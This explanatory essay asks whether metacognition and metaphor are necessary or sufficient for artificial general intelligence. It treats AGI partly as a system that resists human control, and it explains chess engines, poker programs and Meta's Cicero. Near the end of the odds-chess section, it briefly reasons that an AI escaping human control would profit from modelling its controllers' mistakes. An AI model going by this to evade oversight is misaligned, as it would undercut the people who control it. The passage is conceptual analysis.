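# Are metacognition and metaphor necessary or sufficient for artificial general intelligence?

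## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with a wide range of abilities, like a person's, rather than a program that plays one game or does one job. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, and many look for the answer in abilities that seem central to human thought. Two of these are metacognition, which is thinking about thinking, and metaphor, which is understanding one thing in terms of another. Whether an AGI must have such an ability is a separate question from whether having it would make a machine an AGI.

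*Metacognition, metaphor and AGI* (2024), an essay that appeared on 11 August of that year on the blog Intermittent Conjecture, takes up both questions. The blogger's first claim concerns necessity. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. What matters about an AGI is its effect, and one effect that worries people is loss of control.
2. So let an AGI be something of human making that is hard to control because it learns and adapts to attempts to control it.
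3. This definition fixes what the system achieves and leaves open how it does so.
4. Metacognition and metaphor may be key to human intelligence, but a machine need not adapt in the ways people do.
5. Therefore nobody should assume that an AGI, in this sense, must have either ability.

The conclusion is about where the burden of proof lies. The blogger does not show that a system without these abilities could resist control, and grants that resisting control "might well involve metacognition", in the form of a model of its would-be controllers' thoughts. The main support for step 4 is the chess program, which beats every human player and, according to the blogger, uses no metaphor and no model of its opponent's thoughts.

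The second claim concerns sufficiency:

1. People often reason that a certain AI can do X, that X is key to human intelligence, and that the AI must therefore be generally intelligent.
2. This inference holds only if X is sufficient for general intelligence.
3. Whether metacognition or metaphor is sufficient remains an open question.
4. Several earlier candidates, fluent use of natural language among them, did not turn out to bring general intelligence with them.
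5. Therefore a display of X does not establish that a machine is generally intelligent.

Step 2 is a point of logic and hard to dispute. Calling an ability "key to" human intelligence means at most that it is necessary for people, and what is necessary is seldom sufficient. A car needs fuel to run, for example, but it also needs an engine. Step 4 is an induction from past cases, and the only case it names, fluent language, is disputed. *What would superhuman intelligence even mean?* (2023), an earlier essay on the same blog, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both then at Google, think large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) are already AGI, because they converse on many topics, perform many tasks and handle images and sound as well as text. The blogger replies that all of this is a single domain, the arrangement of words.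 If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, fluent language has not failed as a candidate. The progress of language models since then does not settle the matter, because a claim that fluency is sufficient covers every fluent system. A single fluent system without general intelligence refutes it, however capable that system's successors become.

The 2023 essay also explains why the blogger prefers to define AGI by its effects. The blogger objects to arguing that a new development X is a breakthrough on the way to AGI, may even be AGI, and so has enormous consequences. In the blogger's view, the steps about AGI are unnecessary. Cheap internet access changed the world without AI, and a system could fall short of any definition of AGI and still upend people's lives.

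### The abilities

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, divides it into monitoring, which is assessing one's own thinking, and control, which is using that assessment to decide what to do next. A student who notices that she has not taken in the page she just read is monitoring, and when she decides to reread it, she is exercising control. Psychologists mostly measure monitoring, by asking people for judgements about their own minds. *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity* lists several kinds of judgement, including the feeling of knowing an answer one cannot recall and the confidence people report after a decision.

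Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mindreading, is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. A driver uses it when she sees a pedestrian looking at a phone and brakes because the pedestrian has probably not noticed the car.

The blogger also counts such thoughts about other people's thoughts as metacognition. This wider usage has precedent in clinical psychology, where *Psychometric properties and validation of the metacognitive self-assessment scale (MSAS)* defines metacognition as a set of abilities for understanding one's own mental states and those of others. AI researchers use the word even more broadly. Liu and colleagues observe that papers on language models often apply it to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. The 2023 essay similarly criticizes a Google DeepMind paper for using "metacognitive" to cover learning new skills,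 creativity, asking a human for help and theory of mind. To assess a claim that metacognition is essential to AGI, readers therefore need to know which meaning the writer intends.

The blogger defines metaphor as using one's understanding of one thing to understand something different. Someone who tells a speaker "I'm not following you" treats the argument as a path and comprehension as walking along it. The blogger suspects that people listen to an argument with some of the same mental machinery they use to track a person moving through a room.

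An analogy matches the relations in one case with the relations in another. For example, a sock is to a foot as a glove is to a hand. This analogy is not a metaphor, because both pairs consist of a garment and a body part, so nothing crosses from one kind of thing to another. Many metaphors do contain an analogy (an argument has a starting point and a destination, as a journey does), which makes analogy the wider notion. The border between the two is vague because the word "kind" is vague. A manager who runs a company like an army is comparing two human organisations, and it is not obvious whether they are the same kind of thing.

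### Knowing one's own mind and knowing others'

Psychologists usually use "metacognition" for knowledge of one's own mind and "mindreading" for knowledge of other people's minds. Researchers disagree about how the two are related in people. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that mindreading comes first and that self-knowledge is mindreading applied to oneself. On this account, people have direct access to their perceptions and mental images but not to their beliefs, desires and intentions, which they learn about by interpreting themselves, quickly and unconsciously, much as they interpret others. His evidence includes confabulation, in which people sincerely report attitudes and motives they did not have. The rival accounts hold either that mindreading grows out of a prior capacity to know oneself or that the two depend on separate systems in the brain.

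*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, reports experiments that tested for the shared system his view predicts. Participants judged which of two patches had more dots or a lighter shade of blue, then answered yes or no to "Are you confident?". The researchers scored how well these answers distinguished right choices from wrong ones. Twenty-five autistic children and adolescents, a group that tends to have difficulty with mindreading, averaged 0.88, compared with 1.36 for 25 others of similar age and IQ. In a second experiment, university students averaged 1.76 when they did the task alone and 1.13 when they also had to name the emotion in a recorded voice. On a parallel task, in which participants bet on their choices with no mention of confidence, neither comparison showed a significant difference.

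A third experiment replaced the emotion task with one that required participants to identify only the speaker's gender, to check whether any distraction would do the same damage. The result was less clear. After the researchers adjusted for skill at the underlying task, the emotion task did more harm than the gender task, but the evidence was not firm for ordinary sentences. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival, was 1.41 for those sentences, below the researchers' threshold of 3 for firm evidence. It was 3.81 for scrambled sentences, which carry almost no clue to the speaker's state of mind. Nicholson and colleagues concede that naming an emotion may simply be harder than naming a gender.

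The other side has some support from brain imaging. Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, asked 34 students to study pairs of words and then predict how well they and another person they had named would recall the pairs. The right fusiform gyrus, which is linked to memory retrieval, was more active when students made predictions about themselves. The right temporoparietal junction, which many studies link to reasoning about other minds, was more active when they made predictions about the other person. Li and colleagues conclude that the systems are distinct. But their equipment could record only from the surface of the brain, so it missed the medial prefrontal region that earlier studies had connected with metacognition. A defender of Carruthers can add that a single system would receive different inputs in the two cases, since people remember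 their own studying but not anyone else's.

Even if Carruthers is right about people, it doesn't follow that the same is true of machines. A program might track its own errors accurately without representing anyone's beliefs, or the reverse. The blogger's first claim therefore combines three claims: that an AGI need not monitor its own thinking, model other minds or use metaphor. Each could be true while the others are false. The concession that resisting control might well require metacognition applies only to modelling other minds.

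### Three senses of AGI

The blogger's definition makes resistance to control the test of an AGI, but most other definitions do not. In the breadth sense of the term, an AGI is an artificial system that performs well across a very wide range of tasks, by whatever means. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that the blogger complained about, grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range. Its abstract lists a focus on capabilities rather than mechanisms among its principles. OpenAI's charter also uses the breadth sense, with its standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

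In the human-profile sense, an AGI is an artificial system that matches people on every item in a list of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses this sense. It sets well-educated people as the standard and leaves out physical skills and economic output.

A system can be an AGI in one of these senses and not in another. A computer virus that learned from every attempt to delete it and could do nothing else would meet the blogger's definition but neither of the other two. A system that gave expert answers in every field and that anyone could switch off would be an AGI in the breadth sense but not in the control sense. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes a related point about real risks: an AI might defeat people in a struggle over the future without surpassing them in every field.

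The virus example also shows a weakness in the first argument, which is that the blogger does not say how much adaptation the definition requires. If adapting to a few methods of control is enough, narrow systems qualify as "AGI", and it is easy to show that they don't need metaphor because they need very few abilities. If a system must adapt to whatever people try, including persuasion, deception and methods not yet invented, it needs a broad range of abilities, and it is harder to rule out metacognition and metaphor as requirements.

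In the human-profile sense of AGI, metacognition is necessary almost by definition. In *OK, then, what is "abstract thought"*, posted three days before the main essay, the blogger sets out the argument that if an AGI must by definition have every known form of intelligence, and metacognition is one of them, then an AGI must have metacognition. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the definition, which could have used a different list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), whose list comes from psychology and neuroscience, concedes that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to artificial systems. No single ability is sufficient for AGI in this sense, provided that the list has more than one entry and a machine can have any one of them without the rest.

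The breadth sense does not require metacognition by definition, but some of the tasks it covers may be impossible without it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues go further and treat metacognitive capabilities, such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification, as prerequisites for generality. This is consistent with their disregard for mechanisms only if "metacognitive" describes what a system does. A program that asked for help at the right moments would then meet the requirement even if nothing inside it resembled human self-reflection.

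Whether the same systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and could not be settled without further evidence under the fifth, which is based on whether machines can replace human labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is only an illustration.

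### Refutation and evidence

An ability is necessary for AGI if nothing can be an AGI without it, so one general system that lacks the ability would refute a claim of necessity. A proof that such a system is possible would also refute it, because the claim is about what can exist. An ability is sufficient if anything that has it is generally intelligent, so one system that has the ability but isn't general would refute a claim of sufficiency. People are general and have these abilities, which is consistent with both claims but establishes neither. The same is true of a narrow program that lacks the abilities, and this is the first difficulty for any argument from chess programs. A counterexample must also use one sense of AGI throughout, so a system that is general only in the control sense cannot refute a claim about what breadth requires.

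"An AGI needs metacognition" can also mean something weaker than strict necessity. It may mean that minds built like ours need metacognition. Humans need lungs to survive, but fish take oxygen from water through gills. Similarly, if an injury destroyed both self-monitoring and reasoning, we would learn how human reasoning works, but not how all reasoning must work. The claim may also mean that metacognition is useful in practice. Liu and colleagues call it "a foundational component of intelligence", but much of the evidence they cite is about its usefulness. For example, students with better metacognition tend to get better marks, and language models instructed to reflect on their answers often reason more accurately. Such findings give engineers a good reason to build metacognition into a system, but they do not show that a system without it could not be general.

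An ability can also fall short of sufficiency and still be good evidence of generality. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) ÷ P(pass)

The left-hand side is the probability that a system is general given that it has passed some test. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems are general and that 95% of general systems pass. That probability then depends on how many of the other 900 pass.

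| Non-general systems that pass | General systems among the passers | Chance that a passer is general | Chance that a failer is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (450 systems) | 95 of 545 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 5% (45 systems) | 95 of 140 | 68% | 0.6% |

Before the test, any given system had a 10% chance of being general. A pass raises that to 17% in the first case and 68% in the second, though general systems pass at the same rate in both. In both cases, passing is not sufficient for generality, since some non-general systems pass, and not necessary, since 5 of the 100 general systems fail. A failure is still strong evidence against generality in both. The chance that a passing system is general is higher when general systems are more common. If half of the 1,000 systems were general, that chance would be 66% in the first case and 95% in the second.

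All of this concerns passing a test, which is not the same as having the ability the test is meant to detect. A system may pass by memorising the answers, or fail because the questions confused it. The percentages can also change. When only people could hold a fluent conversation, almost nothing without general intelligence passed that test, so fluency was excellent evidence of general intelligence. If the blogger is right about the language models of 2023, they raised the share of non-general systems that pass, and fluency became much weaker evidence.

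## Chess programs

The blogger claims that chess programs, or engines, use neither metaphor nor a model of the opponent's thoughts. *Metacognition, metaphor and AGI* divides the engines this claim covers into classic ones, which score positions with an explicit formula, and newer ones, which use a neural network to do so.

### How a classic engine chooses a move

A classic engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions with a formula that its programmers wrote, which weighs such things as the pieces left on the board and the safety of each king. A positive score favours the engine, and one point is roughly the value of a pawn. Here is an invented search that stops after one move by the engine and one reply:

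| Engine's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Bishop | −2 | +5 | +4 | −2 |
| Rook | +4 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

The opponent chooses the reply, so the engine values each of its moves at the lowest score any reply can produce. It then plays the move with the highest value, which is the knight move. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper search, the engine works backwards from the final positions, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

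Alpha-beta pruning chooses the same move but scores fewer positions. After scoring all three replies to the knight move, the engine can secure +1. The first reply to the bishop move scores −2, so the bishop move is worth at most −2 and the engine skips the other two replies. The first reply to the rook move scores +4, so the rook move could still be better than the knight move, but the second scores 0 and the engine skips the third, having scored six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the best score the engine has found that it can secure, and beta, which matters only in deeper searches, is the lowest score found so far to which the opponent can hold it. The engine stops examining a position once it can show that the position's value is at most alpha or at least beta. If it examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to roughly the square root of the full number, and the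 engine can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, was an engine of this kind. Its speed was up to 330 million positions a second, according to a magazine profile quoted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013).

### What a neural network changes

A network can simply replace the formula and leave the rest of the search alone. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also searches differently. Its network takes in a position and produces an estimate of the game's outcome and a probability for each possible next move. DeepMind trained it entirely on games that AlphaZero played against itself. As Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, explains, the program extends its search one position at a time, each time following the move with the highest value of

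Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. N is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.10 and P = 0.5 that has been tried 80 times scores 0.16. A move with Q = 0.05 and P = 0.2 that has been tried only four times scores 0.45, so the search tries it next. The program applies the same rule from the opponent's side on the opponent's turns.

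Neither design represents the opponent's thoughts. A classic engine stores positions, moves and scores. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), AlphaZero's network receives the current position, some earlier ones and details such as castling rights. Neither program is given information about whether its opponent is a nervous beginner or a champion. The programs also don't compare chess with anything else. The blogger allows that a neural network might be using analogy, since it responds to a position according to its similarity to others, but those others are also chess positions.

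AlphaZero keeps a record of its own search and uses it to decide where to search next. Some theorists would count any such choice of what to compute as metacognition, and by their definition the program has a little metacognition.

### How people play

Human players talk about chess in terms of other things. The blogger's list includes space, time, strength, weakness, walls, gaps and energy. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that one of Deep Blue's pawn sacrifices "fractured" Black's pawn structure and that Black had "loose" pawns and an "exposed" king.

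People also think about their opponent. In the blogger's example, a player senses that the opponent is uncomfortable in closed positions, where blocked pawns leave the pieces little room, and so tries to block the pawns. *Secret of the Masters*, a paper on young players' ability to take another's perspective, cites a brain-imaging study in which novices' right temporoparietal junction became active when they estimated the opponent's reasoning. Li and colleagues found the same region more active when people made predictions about another person.

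### Hofstadter's forecast

The blogger's second argument relies on abilities that people once took for signs of general intelligence, and chess is a clearer example than fluent language. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat everyone. He guessed that such programs would "be programs of general intelligence" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*) and might turn down a game because they preferred to talk about poetry. His forecast implies that beating everyone at chess is sufficient for general intelligence, so a single narrow program that can do it proves the forecast wrong.

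Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. He lost to an improved version 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*. A one-point win over one man does not prove that a machine can beat anyone, but later engines left even the best players without a chance. Deep Blue's abilities were plainly narrow. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, points out that it could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. According to Davis, it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

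Hofstadter had changed his mind by the end of the first match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article that ran in The Spokesman-Review. He now believed that one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue that Deep Blue does think about chess, since denying it is like denying that an aeroplane flies. The two men disagreed about what to call thinking, but neither considered Deep Blue generally intelligent.

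Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. He believed that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it, and that a reasoner that can do this will always be far more adaptable than one that can't. The rematch offers loose support, since *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) attributes Kasparov's defeat partly to his failure to understand the machine's weaknesses. But the machine had also improved, and two matches are too few to separate the causes.

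### Is minimax a model of the opponent?

An engine that predicts the lowest score in each row assumes that its opponent wants to win and evaluates positions exactly as it does, which is arguably a crude model of another mind. *The neural circuitry of expertise* describes looking ahead in chess the same way, with Black having to evaluate how White will evaluate Black's next reply. McGrath and colleagues also found signs that AlphaZero's network encodes whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move.

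However, minimax does not depend on the opponent being like this. If the scores in the table are right, the knight move secures at least +1 whatever the opponent wants or believes, and a poor reply only helps the engine. This guarantee holds because chess, unlike poker or Diplomacy, has two players with opposed interests who can both see the whole position. The engine also cannot represent a belief that differs from its own assessment. For example, it can represent a possible checkmate, but not whether the opponent has noticed it.

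McDermott raises the more general difficulty that any intelligent process, including the brain's, must consist of small steps that look blind individually, so finding no thought in the steps does not prove that there is none in the whole. Checking a program's inputs can still rule out reasoning about a particular opponent's thoughts, because a program that receives no information about its opponent cannot tailor its play to that person's mind. Metaphor is harder to rule out by reading the design, because the design doesn't specify what a network learns.

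### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues examined the network of AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. They scored positions from 100,000 human games on concepts such as king safety, mobility and space. Many of the concepts came from the hand-written formula of Stockfish 8, a classic engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They then trained simple linear formulas, known as probes, to predict these scores from the activity in each layer of the network. The probes did poorly on an untrained network but predicted many concepts well on a trained one. Space was also one of the first concepts to help predict the network's own evaluations of positions.

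The network had therefore learned something close to the players' concept of space, but not necessarily by metaphor. In the study, "space" is a number calculated from the arrangement of the pieces. A person who uses the word also knows about rooms and fields and may draw on that knowledge, whereas AlphaZero's network was trained only on chess. The probes show only correlation, so they cannot establish that the network uses the concept. The resemblance to human thought may also be partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

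In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human games seem to lack, and tried to teach them to four current and former world champions. The players attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions without verbal explanation, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The researchers caution that the sample is tiny, that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from chess positions alone. The figurative language came from the players, one of whom explained a queen move as preparation for a pawn "break".

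### Programs that expect mistakes

Some chess programs benefit from a model of how people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a version of AlphaZero trained on human games. Maia predicts human moves far more accurately than ordinary engines do and can be tuned to a particular level of skill. It represents what players at that level tend to do, but *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it does not explicitly model the thinking behind their moves.

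A model of the opponent can also help a program win. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Against perfect replies it may be lost whatever it plays, so it needs moves that its actual opponent is likely to answer badly. The table of knight, bishop and rook moves shows how this can change the choice. Suppose the opponent finds the best reply with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The average scores are then:

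- Knight: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2.5 = 2.5 − 1.5p
- Rook: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 5p

The rook move, which minimax rejects, is better whenever p is below 5/7, or about 71%. (The bishop move is always worse than the rook move.)

Joshi built this idea into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. His method explores the opponent's replies in the normal way for a limited number of tries. After that it keeps sampling replies in the same proportions, however bad some of them turn out to be. The simulated opponent thus remains fallible while the program searches more deeply on its own behalf. Joshi tested both kinds of search against a fixed opponent, with Leela starting without its queen:

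| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra calculation eventually did harm, because it improved the simulated opponent's replies as well.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. In fast games it scored over 86% against strong titled players. When the organiser allowed more time, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela often steered for closed positions, where its opponents struggled to use their extra material. The blogger's human player bases the same plan on the opponent's discomfort. A program can find the plan from experience of which positions lead to mistakes, without a notion of discomfort. Leela Chess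 Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how Leela's developers supplied such experience by training networks for odds games against an engine that emulates strong human play.

These results show that predicting an opponent's errors is valuable when sound moves alone will not win. A system trying to escape human control might similarly have far fewer resources than the people trying to contain it. It would then have good reason to model their mistakes, though not necessarily their thoughts.

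### From chess to AGI

Chess programs have reached superhuman skill without using metaphor or modelling their opponents' thoughts, although human players do both. This does not show that an AGI could do without these abilities, because chess programs are not AGIs in any of the three senses. They perform well in one narrow field, lack most human abilities and do not adapt to attempts to control them. AlphaZero's method also produced programs that mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but three board games are far from a wide range of tasks.

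The case does undermine the inference that a machine needs an ability for a task because people use that ability for it. How far this applies beyond chess depends on how closely other tasks resemble it. The philosopher John Searle, who dismissed Deep Blue as "a hunk of junk" in the Spokesman-Review article, called chess mathematically trivial because it offers perfect information, and added that it is "not like football or war". Resisting human control would be more like war, because people are not limited to a fixed set of moves and can hide their plans.

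## Poker and Diplomacy programs

Poker players hide their cards and bluff. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises that no rule enforces and then all move at once. People play both games partly by reading each other, but a mathematical argument shows that a program does not need a theory of mind to win at two-player poker. The argument fails for Diplomacy because its players can gain by cooperating.

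### Nash equilibrium

A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better on average by switching while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the rules of such a game treat both players alike, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching strategy alone. Neither player averages less than zero, because a player who did could copy the other's strategy and average exactly zero. The two averages add up to zero, so both must be zero. If the opponent then switches strategy, the opponent's average can't rise above zero,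 so the first player's can't fall below it. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent is thinking. Minimax gives a chess program a similar guarantee, but here the guarantee concerns averages and the player usually has to randomise. Poker favours one seat over the other, so the players must alternate seats for the guarantee to hold.

This safety limits how much the equilibrium strategy can win. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even, while a player who noticed the habit would choose paper and win every round. That player would then lose if the opponent switched to scissors. The drawback is smaller in more complex games, where, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, an equilibrium strategy wins on average against an opponent who makes mistakes.

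### Regret matching

A program can find an equilibrium by playing against itself and keeping a tally called regret. The regret for a move is what it would have earned in a round minus what the program actually earned. The program adds up each move's regrets over all rounds, then chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the totals, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses at random. In this invented example, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1:

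| Round | Program | Opponent | Earned | Total regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

In round 1, paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so their regrets are 1 and 2. After round 3, only paper has positive regret, so the program is certain to play it next. The opponent plays scissors and wins, so rock and scissors regain some probability.

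If the opponent is a copy of the program, the probabilities keep swinging, but each player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose it has fallen to at most ε for both players, and the first player has earned an average of v per round. Then no fixed move would have earned the first player more than v + ε, and no fixed move by the second would have held the first below v − ε. So the second player's average strategy limits the first to v + ε, and the first player's average strategy secures at least v − ε. If both play these average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives this result as a theorem. As ε shrinks, the average strategies approach an equilibrium, which here is to play each move with probability one third.

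### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea to such games by keeping separate totals for each decision point. After simulating a hand, the program works out what the other actions would have earned at each of its decisions.

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, which used a version of this method on a simplified game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game. Late in each real hand, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, designed to leave the opponent no better off whatever cards they held.

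Bluffing came out of the same calculations. If the pot holds 100 chips and the program bets 100, an opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, and so breaks even if a third of such bets are bluffs. If the program bluffs at exactly that rate, the opponent gains nothing from knowing the rate. A program that bet only with strong hands would earn little from them, because opponents would learn to fold.

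Pluribus, the program in Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper, plays six-player poker. It learned entirely from games against copies of itself. When it searches ahead, it allows each player to continue with its precomputed strategy or with one of three variants, which lean towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus uses the same four options whoever it is playing.

Both programs beat leading professionals. The table gives their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand:

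| Match | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, each playing it alone (2017) | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus against five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional at a time | 10,000 | 3.2 |

For comparison, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual winnings at about 5 per 100 hands. Pluribus's two results, with standard errors of 2.5 and 1.5, are less certain than Libratus's, but both were statistically significant.

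Pluribus did not adapt to the professionals' habits, although they could study its own. Libratus did record which bet sizes its opponents used most, and it computed better replies overnight. Brown and Sandholm explain that the purpose was to repair gaps in Libratus's own strategy, and that the repairs worked against any opponent.

Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. In effect, it calculates what an ideal opponent who knew its strategy would believe about its cards. It has no way to represent that a real opponent may have misread the betting or be distracted.

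### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee does not cover Pluribus's six-player game. With two players, an opponent can hurt the program only by improving their own result, and at equilibrium they can't do that by changing strategy. With three or more, one player's change of strategy can hurt a second player and benefit a third.

There may also be many equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who pick places on a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. With three sellers on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9 and 2, 6 and 10. If each seller has a different equilibrium in mind, they might choose 12, 5 and 10, which leaves two of them only two hours apart. Their method is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games with more than two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its playing record.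 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, suggest that learning from self-play may have been enough because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

When players can cooperate, a program needs to know which conventions the others follow. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A program that trained only with copies of itself might learn to keep left, never crash in training, and crash at once where people keep right. The rules of the game don't specify the convention, so the program can't discover it with more computing power.

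Bakhtin and colleagues ran into this problem in Diplomacy without messages. An algorithm that learned by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly among several people, because its play did not fit their norms and expectations. Unconventional play can also succeed, however. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player comments that Diplodocus, a later program for the game without messages, often abandoned areas that people consider vital in order to push into more defensible ones, with very good results. It also once moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which human players would often take as an act of war.

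### Cicero

Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe, and their armies and fleets can support one another's moves, so most plans need another player's help. Cicero repeatedly predicted, planned and wrote messages.

To predict the other players' moves, it started with a network that had learned from human games which moves tend to follow a given board position and conversation. It then adjusted the network's probabilities towards moves that would benefit the player. In simplified form, the adjusted probability of a move is proportional to

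τ × e<sup>Q/λ</sup>

Here τ is the network's probability for the move, Q is the move's value to the player who makes it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the network gives an 80% chance of a retreat and a 20% chance of an attack, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. The predicted chance of a retreat is 78% if λ is 1, 60% if λ is 0.1, and 35% if λ is 0.05. Cicero could therefore allow for a broken promise without deciding whether the message was a lie. It repeated the calculation many times because the value of one player's move depends on what the others do.

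Cicero then chose its own move, looking for the highest expected value against the predicted moves but slightly favoring moves that fitted its conversations.

For each message, Cicero set an "intent", which consisted of its own planned moves and the moves it would try to get from the recipient. It chose the recipient's moves by picking, from those it predicted were likely, the option that was best for Cicero. A language model trained on human Diplomacy conversations turned the intent into a message, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave away too much to an enemy. Cicero revised its plans whenever it sent or received a message.

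Experts rated messages for 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with the plan when the model received an intent, compared with 83% when it received only the board and the conversation. In another test, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would retreat, and it pulled back. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and defended its coast.

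Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's errors. The score doesn't show how much negotiation contributed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy.

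### Language models in multiplayer games

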